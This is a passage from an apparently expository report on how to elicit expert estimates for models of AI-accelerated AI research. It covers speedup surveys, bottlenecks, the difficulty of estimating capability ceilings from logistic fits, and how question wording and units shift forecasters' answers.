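On this estimate, the speedup is proportional to the time horizon raised to the power 0.39. A speedup of 5 instead of 3 gives an exponent of 0.57. If the time horizon grew by another factor of 17, the total speedup would be 9 with the lower exponent and 25 with the higher one. A single scenario can't show whether the relationship is a power law, because some power law fits any single speedup.

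Kwa did not want readers to put much weight on the number. He thought the players might have been too optimistic about how much they would get done, and that the speedup would vary from team to team. The players' estimates would also be too high if the gamemaster was too generous about work that is hard to check, even if the players reported their experience of the game perfectly.

The game also ends after two days, so it can't include the long waits that a project may involve. Kwa sketched a future METR project that takes 42 days, of which the agents work for about 8 hours. Most of the rest is waiting, including 10 days for access to an unreleased model and 14 days for an AI company to review the findings. Even infinitely fast agents would shorten this project by less than 1%, although people's total output could still rise several times over because they can run several projects at once.

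The players did learn things that a direct question about speed would probably have missed. Agents could do around 200 hours of human work overnight, but only on suitable tasks, so researchers had to plan their projects to have such tasks ready by the evening. By the second day, one player was fully occupied with understanding what his colleagues' agents had built. Cunningham, who also played, quickly found himself limited by feedback from other people and by the need to start new experiments. He thought agents could ease these limits by predicting a colleague's comments or a survey's results, so that researchers would ask the colleague or run the survey only when they would learn the most from it.

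METR mostly evaluates AI rather than building it, and Kwa suggested running a version of the exercise about AI research itself. Whichever version METR uses, it can repeat the exercise with real 200-hour systems once they exist and compare the two sets of estimates. That is a good reason to prefer imagined conditions that are only a year or so away.

### Forecasting a threefold acceleration

Researchers can also describe a pace of progress, rather than a company, and ask how likely it is. In August 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute published a pilot survey of 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

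To compare two models, the survey asked how much more compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the algorithms available when the earlier one was made. The developers were assumed to have about three months to adapt those algorithms to the larger scale. No single test can compare models of very different ability, so the survey imagined a panel of experts who would judge whether performance was the same based on the models' economic value.

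The definition is careful but easy to misread. Growing three times as fast means cubing the yearly growth factor, not tripling it. If effective compute had grown fourfold a year from 2018 to 2024, it would have to grow 64-fold a year to meet the condition. The definition also counts growth from any source, so a surge in spending on chips could meet it without help from AI researchers. Both groups thought this unlikely and expected the fastest acceleration in post-training, the work developers do on a model after its initial training.

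By Greenblatt's formulas, the threshold is hard to reach. For AI assistance alone to make overall progress 3 times as fast, algorithmic research has to go 4 times as fast, which takes a serial labour speedup of about 12.

The experts' median probability was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. The survey then asked for the probability under several conditions. If tests showed AI outperforming human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the median was 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. Superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that take about a day, made little difference, since many participants already expected them by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts in the survey thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not, but some superforecasters were much more sceptical.

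METR concludes that AI success on month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the groups. The superforecasters move most of the way towards the experts, but the experts hardly move, which is odd. A single person who answered 20% and then 20.5% would have to be almost certain that AI will reach this level, or think that reaching it is almost no evidence about acceleration. The medians of small groups don't have to be consistent in the way one person's answers do, and METR warns that some of the survey's statistics are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions.

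METR saw signs in the participants' explanations that some had interpreted the concepts differently, despite the detailed definition. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters were split on this. That probably contributed to their disagreement about what would follow. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. The experts' median estimate was above 18% for each event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups raised their estimates when told to assume a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained.

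Later works quote the medians with less of this context. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that forecasters' estimates rose to 18% if AI could outperform people on month-long projects, although only the superforecasters' median had risen noticeably. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists an "8–20% chance" of a tripling among the best evidence for acceleration. Here 8% and 20% are the medians of two small groups, not the ends of an uncertainty range, and the individual answers could have been much further apart.

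In a later survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about things that are easier to observe. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert in late 2025 expected the best score on a test of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. But a modeller can't tell from this error whether the same experts would underestimate a speedup, or by how much.

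### Asking what would hold research back

People who give very different estimates of the speedup often agree about what would limit it. Most of the Forethought interviewees named the time and compute that experiments take. In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026). Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 of the interviews, and data in 5.

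This agreement is some evidence, but weaker than it would be if the samples were random and the answers independent. Both studies recruited partly through personal contacts, and only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part. One interviewee in the Forethought study was glad to hear that others had called compute a bottleneck, because the alternative sounded terrifying, so the answers may not all have been independent.

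Fifteen of the 25 researchers also distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and many expected coming up with ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can easily produce many of both. Answers like these can help a modeller decide which parameters a model needs. For instance, they support separating coding from research taste, as the AI Futures Model does, but they don't indicate how much AI will improve at either.

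Researchers who named the same bottleneck disagreed about how severe it was. Some who mentioned compute saw an engineering problem that larger clusters would solve, while others thought physical limits might rule out explosive growth. Staff at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One former employee of a leading company attributed this difference to experience, having watched progress continue as one objection after another turned out to be wrong. That experience is evidence about the objections raised so far, but all of it comes from a period when humans did most of the research.

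More recent experience has the same limitation. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 of the company's staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but even with all of it, readers could not have told whether a bottleneck lay further ahead. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop, makes the general point that when nobody has seen a major bottleneck, it may not exist, or it may not have started to matter yet.

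Toner and colleagues found that participants talked past each other because they had different pictures of automation. In the first, AI takes over more of the work and each gain speeds up the next. In the second, the same thing happens but the returns are too small to sustain it. The third follows Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that implies speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. In the fourth, researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI can't yet do. A modeller who asks for a speedup should first find out which picture the expert has, because a multiplier of 3 could be the limit in the third picture but a stage on the way to 1,000 in the first.

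Amdahl's law also suggests a better use for the past project with which the Forethought interviews began. If abundant labour made everything instantaneous except waiting for experiments and other things that labour can't hurry, then

speedup of the project = 1 / share of time spent waiting

Researcher 1's answer of 1.5 therefore implies that about two thirds of the project's time went on waiting, and researcher 4's answer of 10 implies that only a tenth did. These are claims about the past, so the researchers could check them against their calendars and the records of when their experiments ran, and a modeller could ask several people who worked on the same project.

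The expert would still have to judge how much of the time spent waiting for experiments could be avoided by better planning. If half of a project's time went on experiments, the formula gives a speedup of 2, but a company with abundant labour might learn as much from half as many hours of experiments, which would raise the speedup to 4. An expert who remembers which experiments failed because of a bug, or answered a question that no longer mattered, can use those memories to make that judgment, but she has much less basis for saying what the company would do with its second year of 900 times the labour.

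## Asking how high a capability can go

A company with 900 times its present research labour might run out of improvements within a few years, or it might keep finding them for decades. To represent this difference, a model must include a ceiling, the level at which a capability or an efficiency gain would stop rising regardless of further effort. Experience is little help in estimating a ceiling, because growth far below it looks almost the same wherever the ceiling is.

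### Two curves that look alike

The usual formula for growth that levels off is the logistic curve. If L is the ceiling and k is the initial growth rate, a capability that starts at 1 reaches this level after t years:

y = L / (1 + (L − 1) × e^(−kt))

Suppose that two capabilities both start at 1 and grow at a rate of 0.5 a year, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 10,000:

| Years | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ratio |
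|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.67 | 2.72 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.4 | 1.06 |
| 6 | 16.9 | 20.0 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 35.5 | 54.3 | 1.53 |
| 12 | 80 | 388 | 4.8 |

If two capabilities have ceilings that differ by a factor of 100, their levels differ by about 6% after four years. Someone could use that difference to estimate the ceiling only if they knew the growth rate exactly. If the capability with the higher ceiling grew at 0.485 a year instead of 0.5, the two curves would stay within 1.5% of each other for all four years.

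*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why the ceiling of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early data. The curve's yearly growth rate is k × (1 − y/L), where y is the current level, L is the ceiling and k is the growth rate when y is far below L. The term in brackets slows growth as y approaches L. At a level of 7, it reduces the growth rate by 7% if the ceiling is 100 and by 0.07% if the ceiling is 10,000. Early data therefore contain plenty of information about k but very little about this slowing effect.

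Some curves grow exponentially until they are halfway to the ceiling and only then slow down, so even perfect data from the first half cannot show where the ceiling is. Sandberg and colleagues think this can happen with new technologies, because the people who buy them first may behave quite differently from the majority who have yet to decide.

Fitted ceilings also tend to be too low. Before the midpoint, estimates drift towards twice the current level, so Sandberg and colleagues suggest treating them as lower bounds unless there is reason to think growth slows sharply from the start. They point out that forecasters kept predicting that world oil production would soon peak, while it kept rising. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, adds that fitting programs flatten the curve as early and as low as their constraints allow. Estimates are much more reliable when the data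 cover most of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) gives an uncertainty of 2.8% for the total amount of oil that the United States will extract by the traditional method, using data that covered 85% of the curve.

### A ceiling fitted to AI progress

AI researchers have had this argument about METR's time horizons. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, February 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's results for 15 leading AI systems and put the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, at 6 June 2025. METR had earlier fitted the same kind of curve and got an inflection point far in the future.

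A logistic curve reaches its inflection point at half its ceiling, so this fit implied that time horizons could at most double from their June 2025 level. METR kept updating its plot until May 2026, and *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that the plot still showed exponential growth. At METR's original doubling time of seven months, time horizons would have tripled in the eleven months after June 2025. Ge and colleagues also weakened the fit by minimising errors in minutes rather than percentages, which let the few most recent systems largely determine the curve.

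Ge and colleagues used the curve to show that forecasts of exponential growth were fragile, not as a forecast of their own, and they said that data alone could not rule out either view. They also proposed a model in which capability is the product of two logistic curves, one for the basic language model and one for the ability to reason step by step. It put the inflection point for reasoning at 6 June 2026, just after METR's plot ended, so the plot can't test it.

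They proved more generally that if several technologies take off one after another, the product of their effects can look roughly exponential until the last one levels off. So a capability that has long grown exponentially could still be about to level off, if no further technology is coming. An expert may know something about whether one is coming that isn't in the data.

A modeller also has to choose a scale on which a ceiling would mean something before asking for one. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks which take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as tasks which take them 30 minutes, so going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. An uneven scale like this could bend the curve even if ability had no limit. Conversely, an AI that beat people at software tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon even if its abilities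 were finite.

### How far software could improve

In a 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden estimated how much more efficient AI software could become before it reached its limits. They estimated that a system could learn 10,000 to 10 billion times as efficiently as a human brain, a gain of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. That is equivalent to 4 to 10 years of AI progress at the recent pace.

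Davidson and Houlden built this range from separate possible gains. For instance, a brain gets little training for its size, and only a small fraction of a person's experience is relevant to any particular job. They thought that better data could make learning at least 3 times and plausibly 300 times as efficient, and allowed another factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the brain's learning algorithm. For some of these numbers, they interviewed people about what might beat the brain and by how much, then asked others to review the results.

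One critic asked why the factor of 3 to 30 could not be 300 or 3 million, since the known physical limits barely constrain it. One of the paper's authors agreed that this factor was "especially ungrounded", because it covered all the improvements the paper had not listed separately, and that the overall range should be much wider. The author still thought the interviews contained some information, because they revealed several large gains beyond the brain when they might have revealed none.

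That defence works better for the bottom of the range than for the top. An interviewee who describes a plausible way to learn 100 times as efficiently as a brain gives a reason to think the ceiling is at least that high. But interviewees cannot describe improvements that no one has thought of yet, so the interviews provide very little evidence about where the gains would end.

The author also argued that 10 orders of magnitude is more improvement than many technologies have ever achieved, and comparable to the gains over the whole history of computing hardware. Over that range, there is a good chance that the returns to research effort would fall below the level needed to sustain acceleration. Progress could then become very slow with most of the possible improvements still unmade, in which case the exact ceiling would hardly affect the model's results.

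### Research taste beyond the best researchers

The AI Futures Model has to extend a human skill, research taste, past the human range. It measures research taste by how much value a researcher gets from each experiment, and assumes that someone at the 99.9th percentile gets 3.7 times as much as the median researcher. The 99.9th percentile is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, so each standard deviation multiplies the value by about 1.5. The model applies the same multiplier as AI improves beyond the best human.

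The developers used their survey with twelve responses to compare the gain per standard deviation from the 90th percentile to the top researchers with the gain per standard deviation from the median to the top. The two are equal if this curve is exponential. The median ratio between them was 1.01 if the respondents had 1,000 researchers in mind, and 0.95 if they had 100 in mind.

A researcher who had gone through the model with its developers objected to extending the curve much further. The curve implies that research ideas at nine standard deviations above the median are 3.7^(9/3), or about 50, times as good, and he had no idea whether that was right. The developers replied that the model also limits taste, so growth is slower than exponential in practice, and that an exponential is a good approximation around the human range. They advised taking the survey with "a huge grain of salt".

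The limits prevent absurd results, but a survey about human researchers can't help much in choosing them. Even the shape of the curve is hard to determine. If value rose in a straight line and still reached 3.7 at the 99.9th percentile, a researcher there would be 1.75 times as good as one at the 90th percentile, compared with 2.15 times on the exponential curve. The survey results support the exponential, but twelve people's impressions are weak evidence for distinguishing 1.75 from 2.15. But at nine standard deviations, the straight line gives about 9 and the exponential about 45 (the objection's 50 comes from rounding 3.1 standard deviations down to 3).

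Research taste is hard to measure even among humans. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better an estimated 53% of the time, just above the 50% expected by chance. The estimate rose to 68% for judgments that researchers had discussed and felt strongly about. Keeping only pairs with a clear gap in scores left a benchmark of 92 pairs, with estimated agreement of 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time.

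Researchers who can hardly agree on which proposal is better have little basis for saying how many times better the best researcher's ideas are. But they may find it easier to judge colleagues by their results over many years, and choosing between proposals is only one part of research taste. A test that scores an AI on how often it agrees with researchers also can't reveal a ceiling above the human level, because an AI with better judgment would lose points whenever it disagreed with them.

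### What an expert can supply

Experts can't observe a ceiling, but they often know things that limit where it could be. The simplest is an upper bound from physics or logic. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are. In the simplest models, an epidemic starts to shrink once a share 1 − 1/R of the population has caught it, where R is the number of people each case infects at the start. If R is 3, that share is two thirds. AI researchers can find similar bounds for test accuracy, which can't exceed 100%, and for the energy efficiency of chips. The known bounds for software are so loose that they exclude very little.

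An existence proof gives a lower bound on how high a capability can go. The human brain shows that learning can be at least as efficient as a brain's, and the best living researcher sets a lower bound for research taste. An expert may be able to raise this bound by combining examples, perhaps by imagining one researcher with the strongest skills of several colleagues. A modeller should ask separately whether chips can reproduce what a brain does.

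Experts can also explain why returns would fall. One commenter on the AI Futures Model suggested that research taste comes from experience with experiments and goes out of date as the field moves on. If so, AI's taste could not get far ahead of the experiments it learns from, and a modeller should link the limit on taste to the supply of compute.

A capability's ceiling is hard to estimate from early data even when the growth rate is known. Sandberg and colleagues simulated a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 and estimated the ceiling 500 times, each time from five noisy points before the midpoint. The average estimate was 0.88 when they did not know the growth rate and 1.04 when they did. But knowing the rate also raised the standard deviation of the estimates from 0.14 to 0.19. The typical error, counting both bias and spread, was just under 0.2 in both cases, so knowing the growth rate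 removed most of the bias without making individual estimates more reliable.

### Asking whether the ceiling is above a given level

If a decision depends on whether the ceiling is above some level, a modeller can often ask the expert for the probability that it is, instead of asking for the ceiling itself. In its pilot survey, METR similarly asked for the chance of a threefold acceleration instead of the size of the acceleration.

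Suppose a government would restrict research on algorithms only if software could become at least 1,000 times as efficient as the brain. One expert puts the ceiling at 10,000 times and another puts it at 10 billion. Their estimates differ by a factor of a million, but both are above 1,000. The government only needs to know how confident each expert is that the ceiling is at least 1,000, so they don't have to agree on where it is.

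The question also copes better with an expert whose range is too narrow. Treat Davidson and Houlden's 4 to 10 orders of magnitude as an 80% interval, with a normal distribution on a log scale. Then compare it with an interval twice as wide, from 1 to 13. In both cases, remove the part of the distribution below the brain's own efficiency, which the brain's existence rules out:

| Ceiling, relative to the brain | Probability it is higher, with an interval of 4 to 10 | With an interval of 1 to 13 |
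|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 96% | 86% |
| 1 million times | 67% | 63% |
| 1 trillion times | 2% | 15% |

For the first two levels, doubling the width of the interval changes the probability by at most 10 percentage points. For a trillion, it raises the probability about eightfold, so a decision based on such an extreme level still depends on how well the expert judges the tail.

Another advantage is that events can settle part of the question. Nobody can confirm a ceiling by watching a capability level off, because it might start rising again, but a capability that passes a level proves that the ceiling is higher. A modeller could ask:

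> Take the least compute that anyone needs on 1 January 2027 to train a system that matches the best model available that day on a fixed set of tests. What is the probability that, by the end of 2040, somebody will train a system that does as well with a millionth of that compute?

An expert's probability of a millionfold improvement by 2040 should be no higher than their probability that such an improvement is possible at all, since people could fail to reach it by 2040 for other reasons. The modeller can then ask how much higher the probability would be with unlimited time and effort. An expert who says 30% by 2040 and 35% with unlimited time thinks the main obstacle is a limit on how high the capability can go. One who says 30% and 90% mainly doubts that people will reach that level by 2040.

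## How wording and units change the answer

An expert who gives a 30% chance of a millionfold gain in efficiency by 2040 might sound more or less confident if asked instead for odds, or for the year by which the gain becomes likely. A framing effect is a change in the answer that comes from the question's wording or units rather than its subject. Surveys about AI outcomes have found some very large framing effects. Fewer researchers have looked for them in parameter estimates, where they are harder to deal with because no later event will show which wording worked better.

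### Every task or every occupation

In its October 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 1,714 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 when machines would be able to do the same for every occupation. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and in 2116 for occupations, though the answers should be similar because an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. The 2016 and 2022 surveys had also found gaps of more than 60 years.

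*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* considers several explanations. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had considered four particular ones, including surgeon and truck driver, and named another they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have made them think of hard cases. Some may also have thought that occupations involve physical work and tasks do not, or have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions asked only what would be feasible. The survey can't separate these explanations because the two versions differed in several ways.

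Earlier questions could affect a parameter estimate in the same way. A researcher who has just listed what AI still does badly may well estimate a lower speedup than one who has just described its best work.

AI Impacts also varied what people had to fill in. Half of them gave the number of years until a milestone would be 10%, 50% and 90% likely. The other half gave the probability that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both formats ask for points on the same curve, so a person with a settled opinion should describe the same curve either way. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the median answers:

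| Milestone | People who gave years | People who gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% in 10 years, 30% in 20, 50% in 40 |
| Every occupation | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% in 10 years, 2% in 20, 10% in 50 |

For tasks, experts put an even chance 20 years away in one format and 40 in the other. When AI Impacts fitted a curve to each person's answers before combining them, it got 17 and 34 years. The same kind of effect had appeared in every prediction question in its 2016 survey and in pilot studies. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) averaged the two formats to deal with this, and the later surveys also combined them, although nobody knows which is more accurate.

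The effect is not always this large. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) used the same two formats to ask 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults when AI systems would have subjective experience. The median forecasts did not differ significantly between formats, but the researchers' answers for late dates did differ in the familiar direction. Researchers who gave years said the chance would reach 90% in 2100, while those who gave probabilities put the chance by 2100 at 70%. Dreksler and colleagues think people who gave years may have forecast too early because they could not answer "never". A modeller who asks in what year AI will speed up research tenfold should allow "never" as an answer.

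AI Impacts also asked researchers for something closer to a parameter, an estimate of how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that extrapolating these estimates at a constant pace gave a median of 19 more years. That is close to the combined forecast of 24 years for every task and far from the 93 years for every occupation. It only weakly supports the earlier date, because the extrapolation ignores acceleration and treats each area separately.

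### Percentages and long odds

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 report on its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament describes a much larger framing effect. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%. In a follow-up survey, it showed people from the same sample ten example probabilities, including a coin flip (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in X in a "1-in-X" chance of extinction.

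The median estimate fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000. For extinction caused by AI, it fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000.

The institute had changed the examples and the answer format together. The examples may have drawn people towards long odds, or the percentage format may have drawn them towards whole numbers between 1 and 99. Researchers could separate these effects with a four-group survey in which half the people using each format see the examples. Odds can also confuse people. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that people may take the larger denominator for the larger risk, so that 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500, and suggests giving the same number in several formats.

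These were members of the public, and experts may be less susceptible. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests that AI researchers' quantitative training might protect them. In its data, people who had thought more about AI risks, and so had more practice with small probabilities, gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability, whereas this framing effect would predict a lower one. But people who already expect bad outcomes probably also think about them more, so this result doesn't show that the experts were immune.

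The risk for a modeller is greatest with extreme values. An expert who thinks software is very unlikely to become a trillion times as efficient as the brain might express that belief as 1% when asked for a percentage and as 1 in 100,000 when asked for odds. Speedups, unlike percentages, have no natural upper limit of 100, but the examples on a form could still influence experts' estimates of them. A form that gives 1.1, 1.5 and 2 as examples may get lower answers than one that gives 2, 10 and 100.

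Percentages can also change meaning between the question and the report. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario of rapid progress best matched events. The average answer was 23%, and the institute initially presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could answer 25% either because they were certain that about a quarter of the panel would choose that scenario or because they saw a one in four chance that everybody would. The institute later corrected its wording.

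### Months, copies and shares of value

The best evidence on how wording affects a parameter comes from a survey that METR ran from February to April 2026. It asked 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students, how much AI was helping them. One question was about speed, and three were about the value of their work:

| What the question asked for | Answer from someone whose work AI makes twice as valuable |
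|---|---|
| Time "in months" to deliver "equally valuable work" to last month's without AI | 2 months |
| "How many copies of you" the team would have to hire if the copies had no AI | 2, or more if copies get in each other's way |
| The fraction of the value that would remain without AI | 50% |

The medians for the three value questions ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, and the median for speed was 3 times. METR expected speed to be higher because of the Cadillac tasks described earlier, but was surprised that the gap was not larger. Someone who spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and gets no help with anything else, has a speed gain of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times.

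The differences among the value questions are harder to explain. METR designed the fraction of value to be roughly the reciprocal of the number of months, but the answers did not match. Diminishing returns could be one reason. Suppose a person working without AI does her most valuable work first, so total value grows with the square root of the time spent. If she would need two months to match what she did last month with AI, she would have produced 71% of that value in the first month. She could then truthfully answer "two months" and "71%", which convert to 2 and 1.4, a difference as large as the whole range of METR's medians. Respondents may also convert months into percentages inaccurately.

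METR had expected the question about copies to get the highest answers, because copies have to coordinate. The answers did not clearly show this. Respondents may have ignored coordination, or may have been reluctant to give a fractional number of people, such as 1.4. A modeller who takes the answers literally would need to convert copies into speed. If quadrupling staff is only as good as doubling speed, as in the earlier example, an answer of 2 copies means a serial speedup of 1.4, while an answer of 2 months needs no conversion.

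METR gave respondents points for inconsistent answers, such as working hours that added up to an impossible total, a value gain that shrank from year to year, or answers to value questions that differed by a large factor. Of 359 people, it removed the 10 who scored more than 5 points. The value measures were moderately correlated, and METR describes the responses as broadly consistent.

The test was lenient, however. A person whose answer in months implied a multiplier of 2 and whose fraction of value implied 8 got only 2 points for the mismatch. About two thirds of respondents had at least one flag, though the most common one concerned how they divided their working time, not what AI did for them. METR also points out that people may have noticed the overlap between the questions and adjusted their answers to fit. The survey therefore shows that few people gave absurd sets of answers, but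 not that most had a definite multiplier in mind.

METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. They knew about METR's earlier trial, in which developers had overestimated how much AI was speeding them up. METR leans weakly towards thinking that this knowledge made their estimates more accurate. But it says they may instead have overreacted to the trial, do different work, or have less freedom to switch to tasks where AI helps most. A future survey could test the effect of this knowledge by describing the trial to a random half of respondents before asking any questions.

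The highest answers look doubtful for other reasons. Seven people gave a multiplier of at least 10 on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the change. It thought agents were doing an impressive amount of productive work in only one of the seven cases, and even there it suspected the gain was in speed or quantity rather than value. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so the sample was not representative.

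Answers also depend on whether a question covers all of a person's work or only the tasks that AI helps with, as with the engineer whose coding sped up much more than her whole day's work. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that in January 2026, seven METR technical staff completed the tasks they did with the coding tool Claude Code 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without it. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the productivity gain and expects the real gain to be much lower.

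METR also asked about value in money, and the median participant said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because the answers varied so much that some people would have paid more than their estimated wage. An employee's willingness to pay is also a poor measure of value that mostly goes to the employer. METR now thinks it should have asked what access was worth to the employer.

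### Speed, time and percentages

Some errors come from the units used. In *Decisions among time saving options* (2008), the psychologist Ola Svenson described a time-saving bias, in which people overestimate the time saved by increasing a high speed and underestimate the time saved by increasing a low one. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found a similar error about fuel in *The MPG Illusion* (2008). Many people assume that fuel savings rise linearly with miles per gallon (mpg), but over 10,000 miles, replacing a 10-mpg car with a 20-mpg one saves 500 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 mpg saves only 200. People chose better when shown the gallons used over a fixed distance.

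Speedups from AI work the same way:

| Speedup | Time for a task that took 40 hours | Share of the original time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 hours | 0% |
| 2 | 20 hours | 50% |
| 5 | 8 hours | 80% |
| 10 | 4 hours | 90% |
| 20 | 2 hours | 95% |

Going from a speedup of 1 to 2 saves half of the original time. Going from 5 to 10 saves only another 10% of the original time, though it looks like a bigger improvement. An engineer who spent half her time coding before AI finishes the same work 1.67 times as fast when coding is 5 times as fast, and 1.82 times as fast when coding is 10 times as fast. If she assumes the second improvement mattered as much as the first, she will overestimate its effect on her work as a whole.

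Asking for the percentage of time saved has the opposite drawback, because large differences in speed become small differences in the answer. Changing the answer from 48% to 52% raises the implied speedup only from 1.9 to 2.1, but going from 88% to 92% raises it from 8.3 to 12.5, and going from 95% to 98% raises it from 20 to 50. Time saved therefore works well for the modest gains that most people have experienced, but poorly for a fully automated laboratory. A model of research progress also requires the amount of work done in a year, which doubles when a laboratory goes from 5 to 10 times its old pace, however few extra hours it saves on each project.

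The phrase "50% faster" is as ambiguous as "25% slower" was in the question about halved compute. It can mean that someone does 50% more in an hour, or that a task takes 50% less time:

| Phrase | More work per hour | Less time per task |
|---|---|---|
| 20% faster | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% faster | 1.5 times | 2 times |
| 80% faster | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 90% faster | 1.9 times | 10 times |

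When gains are small, a percentage increase in speed is nearly equivalent to the same percentage cut in time, so a pilot survey run when AI helped only a little could easily miss the ambiguity in "faster". Above 100%, the word can't mean a cut in time, but a careless reader could still take "300% faster" to mean three times the old speed instead of four. Asking how many hours a 40-hour task now takes avoids the word "faster".

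### Guessing where growth leads

People also tend to underestimate exponential growth. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponential series shown as numbers or graphs. It was not unusual for two thirds of participants to give less than a tenth of the correct figure. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand did not help, and neither did everyday experience of growing quantities.

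METR's survey may contain a mild example. It used the same wording to ask about three dates, and the median respondent estimated a value multiplier of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and forecast 2.5 for March 2027. That forecast is lower than three simple extrapolations. Adding the same amount again gives 2.7, multiplying by the same factor again gives 3.1, and growing the gain above 1 at the same rate (from 0.3 to 1 to 3.3) gives 4.3. Respondents may have had good reasons to expect slower growth, or may have misremembered 2025, so these numbers don't establish that they were biased. But a modeller who sees such a forecast should ask whether the expert expects a slowdown or just added a bit to the present figure.

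A modeller can ask experts for a doubling time and have a computer do the compounding, so that the experts don't have to extrapolate. But a small difference between doubling times can look unimportant when its effect is large. Over three years, the time horizon grows 512-fold at Kokotajlo's doubling time of 4 months and 256-fold at Lifland's 4.5 months. Starting from 12 hours, it reaches about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work, with Kokotajlo's figure and half that with Lifland's. The modeller should show experts these results and let them revise their doubling times. An expert who finds three years of work implausible but still believes in a doubling time of 4 months must expect the trend to slow down, and the model then needs a parameter for that.

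### Asking more than once

The simplest protection is to ask for the same quantity in two units and compare the answers. For the value of someone's present work, an interviewer could use this pair:

> Think about all the work you did last month.
>
> (a) Without AI, how many months would you have needed to produce work of the same total value?
>
> (b) If you had worked for just one month without AI, what percentage of that value would you have produced?

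If value rises in proportion to time, (a) multiplied by (b) should be close to 1. An expert who answers 3 months and 70% gets 2.1. The interviewer can then ask, "After one month you would have been 70% of the way there. What would have taken the other two months?" The expert may describe low-value work that takes a long time. Both answers can then be right, and the modeller learns something about diminishing returns. Or the expert may realise that one of the numbers was a guess. Interviewers also have reason to offer more than one version of a question because METR found that people differed in which version of its value question they found most intuitive. METR also heard complaints of survey fatigue, so interviewers should ask the extra questions only about the few parameters that affect the result most.

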